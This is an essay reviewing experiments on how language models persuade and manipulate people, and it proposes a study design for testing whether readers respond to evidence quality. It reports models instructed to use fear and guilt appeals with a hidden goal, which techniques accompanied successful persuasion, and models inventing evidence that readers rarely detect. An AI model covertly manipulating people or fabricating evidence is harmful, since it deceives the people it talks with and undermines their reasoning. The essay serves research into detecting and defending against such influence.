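In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked an AI to manipulate people. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason or undermines it. They define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader's goals must be transparent, and the attempt should succeed only if the evidence stands up to the other person's scrutiny. This definition is close to reason-responsiveness, because it implies that poor evidence should fail where good evidence succeeds.

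The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Two groups discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had the hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, it had no such instructions and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards.

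Instructing the model to use manipulative techniques made it use them more often. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one with the instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. The instructions' effect on participants was less consistent.

On policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs and got more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to invest their own bonus. On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards.

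None of these conditions varied the quality of the reasons. The manipulative instructions added fear, guilt and other pressures to whatever arguments the model chose to give, and Akbulut and colleagues scored only those pressures. The version without those instructions doesn't meet their definition of rational persuasion, because its goal was hidden. The two versions persuaded equally well on policy, which could mean that the arguments alone persuaded people in both, or that people responded to something else the versions shared, such as fluent and attentive conversation.

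The comparison with the cards is also hard to interpret. In Britain, one set of cards argued that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition because it would speed up arrests, deter criminals and help to find missing children. These are arguments from consequences, and the cards gave very little evidence that the consequences were likely. Over at least five exchanges with a participant, the model could have supplied that evidence, but it could also have described the benefits more attractively or said more.

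The choice in the supplement task involves both desirability and likelihood. One sleep supplement works quickly but carries a higher risk of grogginess the next morning, and the other is slower but safer. A persuader could promote the faster one by emphasizing how pleasant it is to fall asleep right away, or by playing down the chance of grogginess. Both approaches would move a participant's preference in the same direction.

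Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which techniques accompanied successful persuasion. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while conversations that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on a person's surroundings tended to change them more. The model may have used appeals to fear mainly when someone was already resisting it, so the result doesn't show that frightening people is ineffective.

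### Good news for human rationality?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) calls the results of Hackenburg and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues "good news for human rationality". He argues that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no magic words that unlock people's minds. This approach, he says, works better than the tricks psychologists have devised, such as moral reframing.

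He is right that content matters. *Just the Facts*, which appeared almost a year later, supports this point better than the studies he was writing about. Without facts and reasoning, the AI lost about two thirds of its effect on conspiracy beliefs, even though it still expressed sympathy and told stories. That result is hard to explain if people respond only to a friendly manner or to the machine's authority.

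Whether Hackenburg and colleagues' main result shows people responding rationally depends on how they use the evidence. Someone who moved 0.30 points towards the AI's position for every checkable claim, whether or not it was true or relevant, would fit the result about as well as someone who weighed each claim carefully. She would also be much less persuaded by an AI that gave no facts. In the quiz, people followed bad arguments nearly as readily as good ones, although careful weighing might have protected them.

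Still, it can be rational to believe a claim one can't check. If about 80% of an AI's claims are accurate, a person who generally believes it will usually be right. But she will be just as trusting when someone has instructed the model to mislead her.

Stafford describes a pessimistic view in which each political side will use AI to find facts for its cause and will make them up if there aren't any. He compares the way models sacrifice accuracy for persuasion to bullshit in the philosophical sense, where a speaker cares how a statement sounds and not whether it is true. But he expects people to lose trust in models that mislead them, and those models to lose their power to persuade as a result. He also points out that voters in a real campaign will hear from the other side, unlike the participants in these experiments.

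A little evidence supports the first of these safeguards. In the quiz, the AI was about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders on the first question. Its persuasiveness then fell by about a point with each further question, while the humans' held steady. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown suspicious or that the novelty may have worn off.

Learning to distrust an unreliable AI would protect people only imperfectly, because distrust also makes them less sensitive to good evidence. Stafford's optimism is justified only if people can tell good claims from bad ones, or at least reliable models from unreliable ones. In these experiments, people showed little sign of telling good claims from bad ones.

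We can learn even less from these experiments about how people treat an attractive promise with thin evidence behind it. The experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions hardly involved desirability. In those on political issues, investments and supplements, desirability changed along with everything else. None of these experiments varied desirability and likelihood support independently in AI-written messages, and a search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no other experiment that did.

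## Which part a test of AI persuasion should vary

To find out whether people respond to an AI's reasons, an experimenter must choose which of those reasons to make better or worse. Three further experiments are relevant to this choice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people moral advice with or without an argument for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, compared advice backed by good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. The table starts with the earlier experiments that used messages written by people, then lists the other earlier experiments and these three.

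| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments | Consequences and evidence together | Proposal, number of arguments | Attitudes, mainly among involved readers |
| Van Enschot and colleagues | Evidence | Consequences | Nothing detectable |
| Hustinx and colleagues | Consequences and evidence, independently | Proposal, number of arguments | Attitudes, detectably only with the consequences |
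| Šorm | Evidence | Action and consequence | Belief that the consequence would follow |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Models and their instructions | Issue and side | Attitudes, more so with more claims |
| Costello and colleagues | Whether the AI used evidence and reasoning | The AI's aim of reducing belief | Belief, much less without evidence |
| Liu and colleagues | Right or wrong answer | Question | Answers, in both directions |
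| Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulative instructions | Topic | Beliefs and choices, with results that differed by topic |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI or human persuader, and the AI's speed and length | Issue and side | Attitudes, with no AI lead at human speed and length |
| Krügel and colleagues | Whether there was an argument, and who gave the advice | Recommendation | Judgements, about equally with and without an argument |
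| Landes and colleagues | Good, absent or absurd reasons | Recommendation, approximate length | Judgements, towards the advice unless the reasons were absurd |

None of the AI experiments gave every reader the same promised consequence and varied whether the evidence for it was good or poor. The closest was by Landes and colleagues, who asked 663 people in the UK about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. An AI then recommended the selfish option. In one version, it gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. In another, it gave an absurd reason, warning that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

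Judgements moved about 7 points towards the advice when it came without reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. The published averages imply that they moved about 10 points towards the advice when the reasons were good, which wasn't significantly more than 7. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI as long as its advice seems good enough. They may be right, but a rough calculation from their test results suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The advice "without reasons" also mentioned the extra $100, the main reason to sell to the stranger.

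Landes and colleagues found a gap of about 17 points between good reasons and absurd ones, but 14 of those points separate absurd reasons from none at all. If they had compared only good and absurd reasons, people would have looked very responsive to reasons. A contrast with an absurd argument mostly shows that people reject nonsense, so the weak argument in a test should be one that a real persuader might try.

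### Evidence, benefits or both

Suppose an AI argues that a town should start its school day later because pupils will sleep longer. An experimenter could vary the evidence that they will sleep longer, the amount of extra sleep, or both.

The best argument for varying only the evidence is that it isolates people's sensitivity to evidence, which is what we most want to know. If the promised extra sleep is the same for everyone, a difference in attitudes between the groups can't come from how desirable it is. Sensitivity to evidence also protects people from empty promises.

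One objection is that the value of an outcome is a real reason for action. An extra 35 minutes of sleep is a much better reason to rearrange everyone's mornings than an extra 5 minutes. A reader who is equally keen on both is ignoring something important, however carefully she checks the studies, and an experimenter who varied only the evidence would miss this. Varying the benefit also helps check whether readers are paying attention. They find it easier to judge whether a consequence is desirable than whether it is likely, so if even a large change in the benefit has no effect, they may not have read the message.

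An experimenter who varies both desirability and likelihood, pairing each benefit with each kind of evidence, can estimate both effects and see whether evidence matters more when the benefit is larger. But half the readers will read about a small benefit, and good evidence for a small benefit shouldn't persuade anyone much, so the average effect of evidence will be smaller and harder to detect.

Which part to vary depends partly on whether the AI is trying to change a factual belief or a decision. Whether a later school start makes pupils sleep longer is a factual question. If a parent becomes more confident that it does just because the message describes the benefits of sleep more attractively, that is wishful thinking. But those benefits should count when she decides whether the town should adopt a later start. An experimenter who collects only one rating, of the belief or of the decision,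 may therefore confuse wishful thinking with a reasonable response to desirability.

A test of factual beliefs should therefore vary the evidence, and vary desirability only to check for wishful thinking. For decisions, both parts matter in principle. Some invented numbers help show which is more informative to vary.

### Three readers

Suppose three readers each value the extra 35 minutes at +3 and the extra 5 minutes at +1. The first reader multiplies likelihood by desirability, as in Fishbein's formula. She gives the promised benefit a 0.8 chance when the evidence is good and 0.4 when it is poor. The second takes every promise as certain, whatever the evidence. The third relies on cues, such as fluent prose and the fact that an AI wrote the message. All four versions are equally fluent, so her attitude is always 1.2.

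| Version | Multiplies | Follows promises | Follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes, good evidence | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 35 minutes, poor evidence | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 minutes, good evidence | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 minutes, poor evidence | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The classic experiment compares a message that is strong in both respects (the top row) with one that is weak in both (the bottom row). The next table shows that comparison and two others.

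| Comparison | Multiplies | Follows promises | Follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic: strong in both or weak in both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Better evidence for 35 minutes | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger benefit, with good evidence | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

The classic contrast is exactly 2.0 for both the careful reader, who weighs the evidence, and the reader who believes anything, so it can distinguish only the reader who follows cues. Varying the benefit alone doesn't single out the careful reader either, because the reader who follows promises responds to it more. Only the careful reader responds to better evidence.

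Varying only the evidence can't distinguish readers who follow promises from readers who follow cues, because neither group responds to evidence. This suggests running two experiments in sequence. The first would vary the evidence for a large benefit, where evidence is most likely to affect attitudes. If attitudes change with the evidence, people are using it. If they don't, a second experiment that also varies the benefit can show whether people are following promises or cues.

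Starting with the crossed experiment would be less efficient. Better evidence moves the careful reader by 1.2 points when the benefit is large and by 0.4 when it is small, an average of 0.8. Detecting an effect of 0.8 points instead of 1.2 takes 2.25 times as many readers, if attitudes vary as much from person to person in both experiments. The crossed experiment may still be worth the money for someone who wants to know whether people multiply desirability by likelihood.

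Real experiments measure groups, which can contain all three kinds of reader. If half of the readers multiply and the rest follow promises, better evidence for the large benefit will raise the average attitude by 0.6. The average would rise by the same amount if everyone responded to evidence half as much as the careful reader. A positive result therefore shows that evidence moved at least some people, but not that it moved most of them.

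A reader who follows cues also passes the test if the texts differ in more than the quality of the evidence, for example if the paragraph with the good evidence is longer.

### A design

The experimenter needs pairs of texts with the same promise, the same recommendation and equally specific evidence. For the school day, one version could include this sentence:

"According to sleep trackers worn by 4,000 pupils at 40 schools, those with a later start sleep 35 minutes longer."

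The weaker version could replace it with this one:

"According to head teachers' guesses about 4,000 pupils at 40 schools, those with a later start sleep 35 minutes longer."

Both sentences have 20 words and three figures, describe the same benefit, and sound equally certain. But head teachers don't know when their pupils fall asleep, and a reader can notice that without training. The better sentence still leaves other explanations open, since schools that start later may differ in other ways, but it is clearly better evidence than a guess.

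The consequence should be attractive in every version, so that better evidence always counts in favour of the proposal. It should also take the same form in every version. In *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, O'Keefe distinguishes good consequences of adopting a proposal from bad consequences of failing to adopt it. If an experimenter cited longer sleep for pupils under the proposal in one version and exhaustion without it in the other, the versions would differ in more than their evidence.

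A third version would also be useful, one that makes the same promise but replaces the evidence with an equally long, neutral description of the proposal. The experimenter could then see whether good evidence helps or poor evidence does harm. The results of Landes and colleagues show how much this comparison can change the interpretation.

Readers should rate their attitude to the proposal before they rate how likely the benefit is and how much they want it. If the likelihood questions came first, they would draw attention to the evidence, and the experimenter would learn only how people respond when prompted to consider it. As Smith argued in 1972, an attitude score alone can't show whether the evidence changed people's beliefs.

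The experimenter also has to check that people can see the difference between the versions. The best way is to have separate participants each read one version and rate the strength of the evidence. They should all judge the same claim and receive their version at random, because prior beliefs affect such ratings. Explicit ratings are better than the quick sorting task that Hornikx and colleagues tried, which was not a valid measure.

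Passing this check doesn't mean the better version will persuade more. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, people who read good reasons rated the AI's justification more highly than people who read none, and more of them said the reasons had made them rethink. Yet the good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. But if the check fails, a null result in the main experiment means little, because participants can't respond to a difference they don't see.

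Finally, half the readers should believe that a person wrote the text. When Landes and colleagues attributed the same advice to a human philosopher or an AI, people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. Still, the experimenter should ask readers how honest and knowledgeable they think the source is, because good evidence ought to move them less if they distrust its source. Comparing an AI with, say, an anonymous crowd worker would also be unfair, because the worker might seem to know less about schools.

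Using the same texts for both sources isolates the effect of the source much better than having people and AIs write their own. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, but this lead vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If readers in such an experiment responded differently to an AI's evidence and a human's, we couldn't tell whether this was because of the source or because they had read three times as many claims.

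In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI or another participant. They followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Each adviser wrote its own messages, so the difference could come from what the messages said as well as who wrote them.

A fixed text leaves out the back-and-forth of a conversation. An experimenter could instead give an AI a sheet of good or poor evidence and let it argue with people live, but a capable model would probably make up for poor evidence by adding its own reasons. Single messages have kept most of the effect of a conversation, so starting with fixed texts seems a reasonable compromise.

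### How many readers and how many topics

An experimenter should plan for an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, the typical size in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold, the formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of readers per version and d is the effect in standard deviations. For d = 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, so the two versions need 784 readers in total. Landes and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.25, with 207 people per version and a rating before and after the advice. If the true effect were 0.2, the same plan would have about a 60% chance of detecting it.

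Testing whether evidence matters less when it comes from an AI takes many more people, because the experimenter has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. She would need 784 readers in each of four versions, or 3,136 in total, to detect a case where good evidence raises attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations when the source is a human and not at all when it is an AI. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 12,500 readers.

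These figures assume that better evidence has the same effect for every topic, which is very unlikely. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested 336 short arguments about 12 British policy issues, from fracking to a sugar tax. Each argument used one of 14 kinds of rhetoric, such as an appeal to experts, a metaphor or a personal attack. People saw two arguments at a time and said which was more persuasive. On average, appeals to experts were among the most persuasive kinds and personal attacks among the least, but the differences between kinds were modest. The persuasiveness of arguments of the same kind varied much more from one issue to another, and some appeals to experts were among the weakest arguments in the experiment.

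An experimenter with a single pair of texts about school hours can't tell whether she has learned something about evidence or something about school hours. More readers won't help. Suppose the effect averages 0.2 across all suitable topics but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.2. For k topics, with each reader reading about one of them, the number of readers per version is then roughly:

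n = 2 / (0.0051 − 0.04/k)

To detect an average effect of 0.2, the experiment needs an estimate with a variance of at most 0.0051. The choice of topics contributes 0.04/k to the variance.

| Number of topics | Readers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 20,000 |
| 12 | About 1,130 |
| 20 | About 645 |
| 40 | About 490 |

The assumed variation is a guess, but not an extreme one. The typical range of results in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review implies somewhat more variation between studies, though those studies also differ in their participants and methods. Whatever the exact figure, going from 8 topics to 20 would help far more than any affordable increase in the number of readers.

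A reasonable plan would use 20 topics and 800 readers for each combination of evidence and source, or 3,200 readers in total. That is enough to estimate the average effect of evidence from an AI, and to detect a difference of 0.2 between AI and human sources if that difference doesn't vary much between topics. Adding a version with no evidence would require 1,600 more readers. The sample would be far larger than those in the Nijmegen experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people to compare AI and human persuaders.

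Each topic should have at least two wordings of each version, which would give 20 readers per wording. That is far too few to judge any one text, but Blumenau and Lauderdale point out that judging individual texts is unnecessary. A multilevel model can use many small comparisons at once to estimate both the average effect and the variation between topics and wordings. The topics should be ones on which most people have no firm opinion, as in Šorm's experiment.

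Asking readers for their attitude both before and after the message would save money. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the experimenter would need only about half as many readers to reach the same precision within a topic, but would still need the same number of topics.

### Letting a language model write the texts

Twenty topics with two kinds of evidence and two wordings require 80 texts. A person can write that many, but a language model can produce them in minutes and can just as easily produce 800.

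*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 in this way. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, GPT-4 wrote a new message for each person. The content, aim and tone stayed roughly constant while the wording changed, so no single phrase could explain the results. Argyle and colleagues also used machine learning to check that the arguments had similar content across conditions. Messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points.

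Argyle and colleagues wanted the quality of the arguments to stay the same. Changing only the quality of the evidence is harder, because a model asked for a weaker argument may weaken it in several ways at once. It might write "some head teachers feel that pupils may sleep longer", which lowers the stated probability and drops the figures. It might also repair the argument, for example by adding that the guesses agree with earlier research. It is probably safest to keep the rest of the text unchanged and let the model rewrite only the sentence with the evidence. A simple program can then count words, figures, named sources and words like "may".

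Emotion is harder to count. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that when language models added emotional framing to fallacious arguments, readers' accuracy at spotting the fallacies fell by 5.5% relative to the original versions, and their score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. Readers often didn't perceive the emotion the model had tried to add, and they rated the emotional versions as only slightly more convincing. So if a model wrote more movingly about the pupils in the version with poor evidence, the writing might make readers miss the flaw, and their ratings of how convincing the texts were might not reveal that this had happened.

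People should therefore check the texts without knowing which version is meant to be better. They could use the critical questions that van Enschot and colleagues applied to the exam arguments. A second language model could help, but it may miss the same flaws as the first, especially if both come from the same company. Several models and some human writers should produce the wordings, because forty texts from one model may all have the same rhythm and repeat the same phrases, making them less varied than they look.

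Argyle and colleagues used a new text for every reader, so an odd phrase in one text could affect only that reader. But nobody can check thousands of texts beforehand. For a first test, a few hundred fixed texts that people have read seem preferable.

The evidence will usually be invented, whoever writes it, because real studies rarely come in matched pairs. So the experimenter has to tell participants afterwards which claims were false. Jones and colleagues warned people in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end.

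### If readers fail the test

Readers often fail to notice that evidence is weak even when nobody is manipulating them, as the students in Nijmegen may have done with a newspaper article. So if readers respond equally to the sleep trackers and the guesses when an AI is the source, that doesn't show that the AI has bypassed their reasoning.

The experiment by Krügel and colleagues shows why the human comparison is essential. In it, 1,269 Americans each read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, then said whether pushing him was right. The table shows how many thought it was.

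| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

People were as indifferent to arguments when the advice supposedly came from a moral adviser (the lower rows) as when it came from a chatbot (the top two rows), so the indifference has little to do with AI. Without the lower rows, a reader might conclude that people stop using their judgement when they talk to a chatbot. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice because it gives them a way out.

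If readers ignored the evidence only when it came from an AI, that would be more worrying, but it still wouldn't prove manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses the view that manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's rationality. One objection is that people often accept testimony at face value because they consider the source credible, and nobody calls that manipulation. Similarly, a reader may ignore the head teachers' guesses because they trust the AI to have good grounds for its recommendation.

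Whether this trust is reasonable depends on whether people can tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants talked to an AI that was always right and others to one that was always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The questions were puzzles chosen because people often get them wrong, so errors may be easier to notice elsewhere. But here, people without feedback had no reliable basis for deciding whether to trust their AI.

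### If readers pass it

Readers who respond to better evidence can still be misled, because an AI can invent the evidence. In the example, a dishonest model could make up sleep-tracker data instead of citing head teachers' guesses. The careful reader would then rate the proposal at 2.4 instead of 1.2, even though she reasoned well from what she read.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people rarely catch such inventions during a conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. These are only correlations, since the researchers didn't assign false claims at random, but they give little reason to expect readers to see through a well-written fabrication.

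So the test can show whether people take the quality of the evidence they are given into account, but not whether that evidence is genuine. True information about which claims are measurements and which are guesses would help people little if they ignore the difference, but those who use it can be protected if someone makes sure the evidence is genuine or gives them a way to check it.

An experimenter could test this protection with texts that look equally convincing. Half the texts would cite a real study and the other half an invented one. Half the readers would have a search engine and time to use it. Readers who can't check, even sensible ones, should respond about equally to both kinds of text. If readers who can check are persuaded less by the invented studies than by the real ones, access to sources protects at least some of them.
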